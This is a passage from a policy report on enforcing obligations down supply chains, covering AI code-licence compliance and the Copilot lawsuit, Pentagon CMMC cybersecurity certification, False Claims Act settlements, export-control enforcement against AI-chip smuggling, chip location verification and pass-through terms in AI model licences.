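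*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models on programming tasks based on existing open-source code. Even among the best performers, 0.88 to 2.01 percent of answers were so similar to existing code that they were unlikely to have been written independently. Most of the models failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code. Tasks drawn from published code probably encourage copying more than everyday work does, and newer models may behave differently. But programmers now accept so much AI-written code that even a much lower rate could affect many products. Some tools, including GitHub Copilot, offer a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code.

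In 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. One of their claims used section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing information such as an author's name or copyright notice from a work. A successful claimant can receive at least $2,500 for each violation without proving any loss, so the claim could have given authors a powerful remedy when their notices disappear. The trial judge dismissed it because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He let them appeal on that point before the rest of the case went ahead.

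The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. He argues that the programmers were trying to expand a narrow provision into a new kind of copyright liability.

The appeal did not settle whether training a model on GPL code infringes copyright, or whether Copilot's output does, because the programmers had not sued for infringement. It also left open their claim, which the trial judge had allowed to continue, that the companies had broken the terms of open-source licences. A programmer can still sue a company that distributes a substantial copy of their GPL code, even if an AI tool supplied it. But they must find the copy in a product that may not include the project's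 name or licence.

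## Checking compliance below the prime contractor

The coating firm in the Navy radar example is a third-tier supplier, so the Navy has no contract with it and never sees its purchase orders. Federal rules make prime contractors report their larger first-tier subcontracts to a public database. Officials could look up the antenna maker there, but nobody has to report the machine shop's order to the coating firm. The Navy would have to ask one company after another down the chain to learn whether the coating firm received clause 7012. Checking whether the firm obeys the clause is harder, because compliance depends on how the firm runs its computers.

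### From promises to certificates

Clause 7012 gave Defense Department contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. At first, a firm promised to meet them by bidding for a contract, but did not have to prove that it complied.

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in July 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting cybersecurity requirements. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, traces the certification programme to that finding. Congress ordered the department to develop a framework for contractors' cybersecurity, and in November 2020 a new rule required contractors to score their own compliance.

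A firm starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. Suppose the coating firm has failed five of the five-point requirements, four of the three-point ones and ten of the one-point ones:

110 − (5 × 5) − (4 × 3) − (10 × 1) = 63

The lowest possible score is −203. The firm enters its result in a department database. Under the 2020 rule, a contractor had to check that a supplier had scored itself before giving it covered work, but a poor score did not disqualify the supplier. Contractors can see only their own entries in the database, so the machine shop would learn about the 63 only if the coating firm told it.

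CMMC certification added a pass mark and, for more sensitive work, an outside examiner. Its three levels work as follows.

- Level 1 covers routine contract information that is not meant for the public. The firm checks itself against 15 basic requirements every year.
- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, the broader category that includes the Navy's drawings, and applies all 110 requirements. Some firms may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need a private assessment organisation to certify them every three years.
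- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors do the checking.

A firm can pass Level 2 provisionally with 88 points if it fixes the remaining gaps within 180 days and none of them is too serious to postpone. The coating firm, with 63, would fail and could not take the order.

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second was due on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it in July. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* explains that this phase would have required outside certification at Level 2 for subcontractors as well as prime contractors. For now, the department will rely on self-assessments and what the Department of War calls "select government-led assessments". The machine shop therefore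 again relies mostly on the coating firm's own assessment, although the firm must now reach a pass mark and an executive must affirm the result each year.

The second phase might have failed even without the suspension. Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 76,600 firms would eventually need outside certification at Level 2. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025. Certifying 76,600 firms every three years would require each organisation to complete about 278 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought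 the programme needed thousands of assessors.

### What the audits show about lower tiers

The inspector general's 2019 audit is the main official evidence that firms break the security rules after accepting them. The auditors tested the networks of about ten contractors and found basic failures, such as weak passwords and logins that needed only a password. They also found that contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved controlled information. The sample was small and not random, so it cannot give an industry-wide rate of non-compliance. The audit tested firms with defence contracts of their own, not the small suppliers further down. Those suppliers probably do no better, since they have fewer security staff.

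GAO's 2026 report examined the department's plans rather than contractors' computers. It gives no new failure rate, but it shows how little checking the department was ready to do. Managers of the certification programme wanted about 113,000 acquisition staff to take an introductory course on it within a year of its launch. By September 2025, the voluntary course had been available for seven months and 267 of them had finished it. A separate course for staff who draft contracts, which covers passing the requirements to subcontractors, had only just opened.

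GAO also criticised the department for having no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers would defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that firms do what they have promised. Waivers would also be unavailable for work that only contractors cleared to handle secret information can do, so those contractors' suppliers would still need certificates even if no assessor was available.

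The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, which employs the government's own assessors, handles Level 3 assessments. It must also inspect private assessment organisations before they can certify anyone else, and 14 were waiting for that inspection in December 2025. The department buys from about 200,000 companies, so the centre cannot realistically inspect many third-tier suppliers as well.

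Even a full programme of inspections would miss leaks that begin with unmarked information. Each firm has to recognise covered information to know when it must pass on clause 7012. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors have told the department it marks controlled information inconsistently. If the Navy fails to mark a drawing, the machine shop may send it to the coating firm with an ordinary purchase order. The coating firm would then have no certificate and no reason to seek one. Both firms may believe they have complied, and an assessor who visits the machine shop may not notice the mistake.

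A count of certificates also would not show whether the drawings are safer. In 2021 GAO found that the department had set no measures of results, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. The department has since adopted GAO's recommendation to develop such measures.

### How the False Claims Act gets round privity

The Navy cannot sue the coating firm for breach of contract, but the federal government may be able to sue it for fraud under the False Claims Act. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or *causes* someone else to submit one. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

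The Supreme Court applied the False Claims Act to a subcontractor in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). A supplier sold falsely marked electron tubes to a company that made radio kits for the Army, and the radio company billed the government for the kits. The supplier never billed the government itself, but it was liable for causing the false claims. The court imposed three penalties, one for each of the supplier's shipments, rather than one for each of the radio company's 35 invoices.

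In 2008 the court narrowed this route in a case about generators for Navy destroyers. It required proof that a subcontractor intended the government itself, not just the prime contractor, to pay the false claim. Congress removed that requirement the following year. A "claim" now includes a bill sent to a contractor if federal money will cover part of it and the work serves a government programme.

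Suppose the coating firm accepts clause 7012 and tells the machine shop that it scored 105, knowing its true score is 63. The machine shop gives it the order, and the Navy pays for the work in the price of the radar. The government could sue the coating firm even with three other companies between them.

It would have to show that the lie was material, meaning that it could naturally influence a decision to pay. If officials knew about similar failures and paid anyway, a court may conclude that they did not care about the requirement. A defendant might cite the July suspension as evidence of this, but the department said when announcing the suspension that contractors and subcontractors still had to comply with clause 7012.

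The government must also prove knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An honest mistake is not enough, but a manager who signs a yearly affirmation without checking anything takes a serious risk.

The Act does not bind a supplier to a clause that was left out of its contract. If the antenna maker omits 7012 from its order to the coating firm, the coating firm's invoice is not false merely because its network is insecure. The government could pursue the antenna maker if it omitted the clause knowingly. The Act therefore makes the duty easier to enforce against a distant supplier that accepted it, but helps much less when a company higher in the chain did not pass the duty on.

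### Cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud by contractors in 2021. Its press releases describe the following settlements, among others.

| Defendant | Date and payment | Alleged failure | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | June 2024; $7.6 million and $3.7 million | Skipped required security tests before launching a website for federally funded rent aid in New York | Guidehouse was the prime contractor and Nan McKay its subcontractor |
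| MORSECORP | March 2025; $4.6 million | Left a false security score in the department's database | Contractor to the Army and Air Force |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025; $8.4 million | Used an internal system without the required controls for defence work | Raytheon's work included both contracts and subcontracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025; $875,000 | Ran a laboratory without antivirus software and submitted a misleading campus-wide score | Contractor to the Air Force and a defence research agency |
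| Swiss Automation | December 2025; about $421,000 | Protected drawings of machined parts inadequately | Supplier to defence contractors |

MORSECORP's case shows how unreliable a self-assessment can be. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in the settlement, whereas most of the other defendants settled without admitting liability. For more than two years, nobody relying on the database could have seen that the score was wrong, though one company's error doesn't show how accurate scores are on average.

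Swiss Automation is the closest match to the machine shop in the radar example. It made parts for companies that sold to the Defense Department, and the government recovered money from it despite having no contract with it. Nan McKay was also a subcontractor, though on a programme run by a state. Both seem to have dealt directly with prime contractors, so neither case shows the government using the Act against a third-tier supplier, though the law allows it.

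The government also depends on people inside a company to report fraud. Anyone who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. A former Raytheon engineering director received about $1.5 million, and whistleblowers also started the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech cases. But a coating firm with a dozen employees may have nobody who understands the 110 requirements well enough to notice a false score. Its smaller invoices also make a lawsuit less attractive to a whistleblower's lawyers.

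### The burden on small suppliers

Small firms make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, and many complain that customers send them more clauses than they can understand. A purchase order may list dozens of federal clauses by number, without their text. A machine shop that questions them risks losing the order, whereas signing has no immediate downside. A chain of signed contracts can therefore look complete even when some firms in it do not know what they promised.

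Two surveys published in August 2026 are consistent with this complaint. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that contractors had become more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which ran the surveys, sell security and compliance services, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared.

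Other firms may stop selling to the government. Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, said compliance cost up to about $600,000 and affected more than 100,000 small businesses, GovConWire reported. The department estimated that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, according to GAO. Much of the difference is probably the cost of meeting the security requirements themselves, which the department left out because clause 7012 already required firms to meet them. Suspending outside certification saves compliant firms only the assessor's fee, while firms that had not met the requirements as promised also avoid the larger cost of meeting them.

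The department says that CMMC is driving innovative companies out of the defence market. Some have probably left, but small firms were leaving long before the programme existed. Congress's auditors found that the number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by 43 percent between 2011 and 2020. That figure covers only firms that contract directly with the department, so it does not measure how many third-tier suppliers have left.

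Supporters of certification reply that it makes security a condition of sale. They argue that a supplier must do the work to get a certificate, whereas it can sign a clause without reading it, and that its customer can ask for the certificate before placing an order. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the programme, called its market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, already had Level 2 or were still working towards it. Some prime contractors may want the certificate even if the government does not require it, since it protects them if a supplier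 turns out to be insecure.

Davies objects that a certificate records a firm's security only on the day of the assessment. She told a conference in September that more than half of the about 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. But Harper also reports that she acknowledged the assessors' concern about how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and said, "This is still something that we need to resolve."

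## Detecting and punishing unlawful re-exports

If the Turkish firm in the earlier example ships its American signal analyser to Russia without a licence, it breaks US law whatever its contracts say, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may never find out. The Texas exporter filed an electronic record with the US government when the analyser left for Germany. US law requires no such record for the later moves from Germany to Turkey and from Turkey to Russia, so BIS has to work out what happened from other evidence.

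### How BIS learns of a violation

BIS specialists start by checking licence applications and records of shipments leaving the United States for warning signs, such as a newly founded company ordering equipment it has no obvious use for. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, found specialists searching millions of rows of data largely by hand. One looked at shipments 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old, and most did not know about or use the bureau's guide to choosing high-risk shipments.

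A suspicious shipment may lead to an end-use check, in which an American official visits the foreign buyer. The official may visit before the goods leave, to establish whether the buyer is genuine (a pre-licence check), or after they arrive, to establish whether the buyer still has them and is using them as agreed (a post-shipment verification). The official then recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check may be rated unverified if, for example, the buyer refused access. If an official visited the German distributor and found the analyser gone, the distributor would have to explain where it went, which might lead BIS to the Turkish firm.

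BIS usually arranges these visits in advance with the foreign government or the company. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cited reporting that smugglers had used such advance notice to make missing servers appear to be in place.

Manufacturers sometimes know more than BIS, because customers come to them for repairs and software. In October 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation after one of its chips turned up in a Huawei product. Nvidia inspects some of its customers' data centres. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the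 chips went to China.

Investigators also compare different countries' trade statistics. If Germany records €10 million of controlled electronics leaving for Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyzstan records €2 million arriving, the rest may have gone to Russia. But the two countries may also have classified the goods differently or counted them in different months, so investigators can treat a mismatch only as a lead.

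The most direct evidence comes from Russian missiles and drones that Ukrainian investigators take apart. The markings on a chip usually identify its maker and often its batch, which the maker can trace to a distributor. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Russia may have bought a recovered chip lawfully years before the controls began, so finding one does not prove an unlawful re-export.

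### How much BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The year before, its officers conducted just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. The same findings state that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. If there were 11 of them throughout the year, each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often across several countries. BIS reports that it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026, but it does not say how many work abroad.

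The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS opened for exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. Exporters made about 9.35 million shipments there in that time, so BIS selected only about one in 14,600 for verification. Most of the shipments were probably ordinary goods that needed no licence, so the rate for sensitive items must be higher.

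BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks on shipments it had selected, and its staff left another 76 files open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Because of the delays, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list, so their next orders did not get the extra scrutiny they should have.

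The ratings cannot show how often buyers divert goods. Of 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officials rated 80 percent favourable, 6 percent unfavourable and 14 percent unverified. BIS chooses shipments that already look risky, which should raise the failure rate. But officials visit only the buyers they can identify, and a buyer who passes may resell the goods the following week. The State Department runs a separate programme for exports of military equipment. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* presents this result as progress. The gap between the two programmes may reflect how each agency picks its cases as much as how buyers behave.

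### Fines against manufacturers

The largest standalone fine BIS has imposed concerned goods made outside the United States. In August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more products made for Huawei using American technology. The other two big makers of hard disk drives stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate sold it about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, over the next 13 months. Seagate had read the rule as applying only to equipment used in the last stage of manufacture, while BIS applied it to the whole process. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years, which BIS estimated was more than twice the company's profit on the sales. The violation was easy to spot because Seagate's competitors had publicly stopped supplying Huawei and Republican staff on a Senate committee had named Seagate in an October 2021 report.

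Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design software and hardware to a Chinese military university on BIS's Entity List, and staff in China knew that the university was buying under another name. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million and to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case, with combined penalties of about $140 million. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for supplying chipmaking equipment to a company on the same list. BIS describes this as the legal maximum, which is normally twice the value of the transactions, so the sales were probably worth about $126 million.

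BIS cites such cases as evidence of much tougher enforcement. It counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But Cadence alone accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, so the increase is weak evidence that an ordinary violator is more likely to be caught. The bureau's 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 are not a good measure of re-export enforcement either, because they include cases of gunrunning to Mexico and false paperwork for stolen cars.

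A fine of twice the profit deters a company that cares only about money if it expects BIS to catch it more than half the time. If it expects a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine is half the profit. Prison sentences and lost reputation add to the deterrent, at least for people and companies within reach of American courts.

### The AI-chip prosecutions

Most of the recent criminal cases concern Nvidia chips that companies need a US licence to send to China. Prosecutors describe broadly similar methods: intermediary companies, false paperwork and shipment through third countries. The table separates guilty pleas from charges, which prosecutors still have to prove. It draws on three Justice Department publications: *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) and *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding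 Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

| Case | Goods | Guilty pleas | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported, or nearly exported, from October 2024 to May 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, October 2025 | Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, late 2025 |
| Super Micro, a server maker in California | $2.5 billion of servers allegedly sold through intermediaries in Southeast Asia | Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, October 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, March 2026; Shuwei Shao, December 2026 |
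| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | None | Greg Lui, October 2026 |

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reported Sun's plea. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The intermediary allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers. The original indictment specifies only $510 million of them as reaching China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors allege that most of the others went there too.

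In a smaller case in Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 in connection with a company named like an estate agency. They allege that the group exported 400 older Nvidia chips to China before agents stopped a shipment of 50 newer ones. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) totals the four cases at about $974 million. That figure includes both completed and attempted exports, and for Florida it counts payments received rather than the value of the chips.

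Nearly all these cases began with someone in the United States who bought or sold the chips. BIS has much less power over a trading company in Southeast Asia with no American assets, although the re-export rules bind that company too. BIS can put the company on the Entity List, as it did with 142 organisations in 2025, but the owners may be able to start again under a new name. Investigating and closing a case also generally takes four to five years. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened in the two years the inspector general reviewed.

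### How many AI chips get through

No agency counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes, small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies that act as fronts. They gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn at random. As a rough check, they found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000, though they consider those data unreliable.

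Epoch AI's median estimate, made in April 2026, is that the AI chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate uses the H100, a standard AI chip, as its unit because newer chips are several times as powerful.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, its researchers added up publicly alleged diversions (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so their agreement is only limited support for the figure.

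The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total really reached China, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. It rises to 1.5 million if they detect a tenth and falls below 190,000 if they detect four-fifths. Epoch's median assumption is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

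Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 in the list of allegations. Epoch treated them as separate because Megaspeed did not appear to be the intermediary in the first Super Micro indictment. But in December 2026 the Justice Department alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". If both entries include some of the same chips, Epoch's starting figure is too high.

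The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. For 2024, Epoch's median estimate is 169,000 chips and CNAS's estimate is about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS model, and Epoch took much of its second method from that model too.

Epoch's median estimate of leaked computing power is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's. A small share of all transfers can therefore supply a large share of the target country's computing power.

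### Western parts in Russia

Trade in ordinary electronics is harder to stop, because the parts are cheap and thousands of distributors sell them. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues estimated in January 2024 that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of goods important to its weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They used Russian customs records, which show the country that shipped a product and often the company that made it. The total includes goods from Chinese makers that no Western rule covers, so it measures Russia's supply, not violations of the re-export rules.

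A fall in value may also understate the effect, because higher prices meant that Russia got much less for the same spending. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the contract clause the EU requires under Article 12g. Exporters had to include it in new contracts from March 2024 and in most older ones by the end of that year. In the same period, the United States threatened foreign banks that financed trade for Russia's military industry, so either measure could explain a fall in shipments through Central Asia. Researchers could compare products covered by the clause with similar products outside it, sold to the same countries before and after March 2024. They would also need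 to know how often European exporters enforce the clause, because those that never check where their goods went will rarely have a reason to enforce it.

### Judging the controls

Critics conclude from these figures that the controls are failing. CNAS argues that smuggling is probably large enough to significantly undermine American policy. It calculates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit on three reported deals, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. If a third of China's AI computing power is contraband, determined buyers can get American chips.

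Defenders reply that a control can work even if some goods get through, by making them more expensive, slower to arrive and scarcer. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Its median estimate of the total computing power of China's smuggled chips is about what one American company, xAI, had at the time. Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered openly.

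The price evidence is mixed, though. The buyer in one large order listed by Epoch paid roughly double the manufacturer's price, but in another the markup was under 30 percent. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that renting a server with older Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. Such low prices are hard to reconcile with severe scarcity, although some Chinese companies had bought such chips before the controls began.

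Better data on chip prices and on where smuggled chips end up could settle much of this. A large and lasting gap between Chinese and foreign prices for the same chip would support the defenders, while a shrinking gap would suggest that smugglers had caught up with demand. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, so thousands of small purchases spread across the country would help Chinese developers less than a few large ones.

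Random inspections would help most, because BIS now mainly checks shipments it suspects. If its officers looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips outside the United States and could not find 30 of them, the estimated missing share would be about 3 percent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The real margin would be wider because chips tend to disappear in whole consignments, so BIS would need to sample many buyers.

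### Location verification

A chip could also report where it is. Under the most common proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a digital signature that only it can produce. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the journey both ways. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore therefore cannot be in China.

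Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else, or keep the chip offline. BIS could treat prolonged silence as a reason to inspect. The method would not identify who is using the chip, so it would not catch a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia.

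CNAS proposes that BIS require such checks as a condition of export licences, which BIS could do without a new law. Chip owners abroad would periodically prove that their chips were not in China, and BIS would learn which consignments had gone missing and who had sold them. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers, which smugglers have no reason to install.

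The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require a location mechanism on advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore apply to later transfers as well as the first sale.

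The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that without it BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and freer exports, which help smugglers. Opponents worry about security, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit the mechanism to attack the systems that use the chips. Software that only signs a timed reply gives attackers less to work with than a feature that can track or disable a chip remotely. Foreign buyers may distrust both. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied building any such features.

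Congress has moved slowly on the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder the week before. In July, a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, *Tech* (2026), reported that Senate leaders planned to add the bill to the annual defence policy act. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

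A separate bill would pay whistleblowers who report export violations, much as the False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud by defence contractors. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025).

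## What AI model licences ask each recipient to pass on

Developers cannot track downloaded model weights in the way that engineers can track a chip built to report its location. Those who want to forbid certain uses therefore put the ban in the licence and require recipients to pass it on.

Four licences show the main ways of passing terms on to each recipient. The first is OpenRAIL-M, which BigScience, an international research collaboration, published in 2022 and based on the licence for its language model BLOOM. The others are Meta's licence for its Llama models, Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4, and the licence that the Chinese company DeepSeek used until early 2025.

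### The RAIL family

OpenRAIL-M is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Licences whose names start with "Open" allow general use, those starting with "Research" allow only research, and those starting with plain "RAIL" are for proprietary releases. The last letter shows what the licence covers, with M for a model, S for source code and A for an application.

Developers who want their own list of forbidden uses can assemble a licence with an online generator, which McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) describe in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. The generator inserts ten mandatory restrictions and offers 15 optional ones. People created 308 licences with it in its first 14 months, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half source code. Each licence has a unique identifier and a reference to the template version, so a later recipient can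 check which text applies.

Customised lists suit specialised models, but a firm that combines models may have to obey several slightly different lists. In an earlier paper, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) proposed letting developers choose from standard clauses rather than write their own.

### What the licences forbid

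The lists overlap heavily. The 2024 paper compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The four licences differ more in their other entries.

- **BigScience** also forbids harassment, medical advice and predictions that a particular person will commit a crime.
- **DeepSeek** used a similar list but added a ban on any military use.
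- **Meta** forbids military use, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things, in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. An electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, although it may use the model for unrelated work. Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case.
- **Google** forbids sexually explicit content, with exceptions for science, education and art, and automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as housing and employment. These bans appear in the 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*.

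None of these lists clearly forbids the security company in the earlier example from secretly following a client's employees. Google's policy comes closest, because it mentions "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". But it gives this as an example of generating harmful content, and the company could argue that analysing a video doesn't generate any. Meta's policy mentions espionage as an example of activities that risk death or injury. It also forbids collecting private information, but only when the user has no legal right to it. BigScience and DeepSeek restrict some uses of personal information but don't mention surveillance. A developer who wants to ban covert surveillance would need a more specific clause.

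### What each distributor must pass on

Under BigScience's licence, anyone who shares the model must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in the agreement that governs the next recipient's use. They must also tell the recipient about the restrictions and supply a copy of the licence. DeepSeek adopted this wording almost unchanged. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern the older Gemma models, impose nearly the same duties.

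If the fine-tuning firm in the surveillance example starts with an older Gemma model and publishes its version, it must put Google's use restrictions into its own licence and tell people who download the model about them. It must also attach Google's terms, mark the files it has changed and include a short notice file.

The app maker runs the model on its own servers, so the security company never receives the weights. The ordinary GPL would therefore impose no duties on the app maker. But Google counts a hosted service as distribution, so the app maker must put the restrictions into its terms of service, notify the security company and give it a copy of Google's terms. It may omit only the notice file. If everyone complies, the security company promises the app maker that it will obey the restrictions.

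Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires less. The fine-tuning firm must attach a copy of the licence and a notice file, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The firm does not have to write Meta's restrictions into its own contract, because the attached licence incorporates them by reference, with a web link to the policy that contains them.

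The app maker's duties under the Llama licence are less clear. It must supply the licence "with any such Llama Materials", but its customers receive none. In its FAQ, Meta nevertheless treats a service built on Llama as a derivative work, and expects the service's documentation to include the licence or a link to it. If the documentation only links to the licence, the security company would have to follow that link and then another to reach the list of forbidden uses.

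### What counts as a derivative

The licences differ most over models trained on another model's outputs.

| Licence | Fine-tuned model | Model trained on outputs | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Derivative | Derivative, if meant to perform similarly | Counts as distribution |
| DeepSeek's earlier licence | Derivative | Derivative, if meant to perform similarly | Counts as distribution |
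| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Derivative | Derivative, if meant to perform similarly | Counts as distribution |
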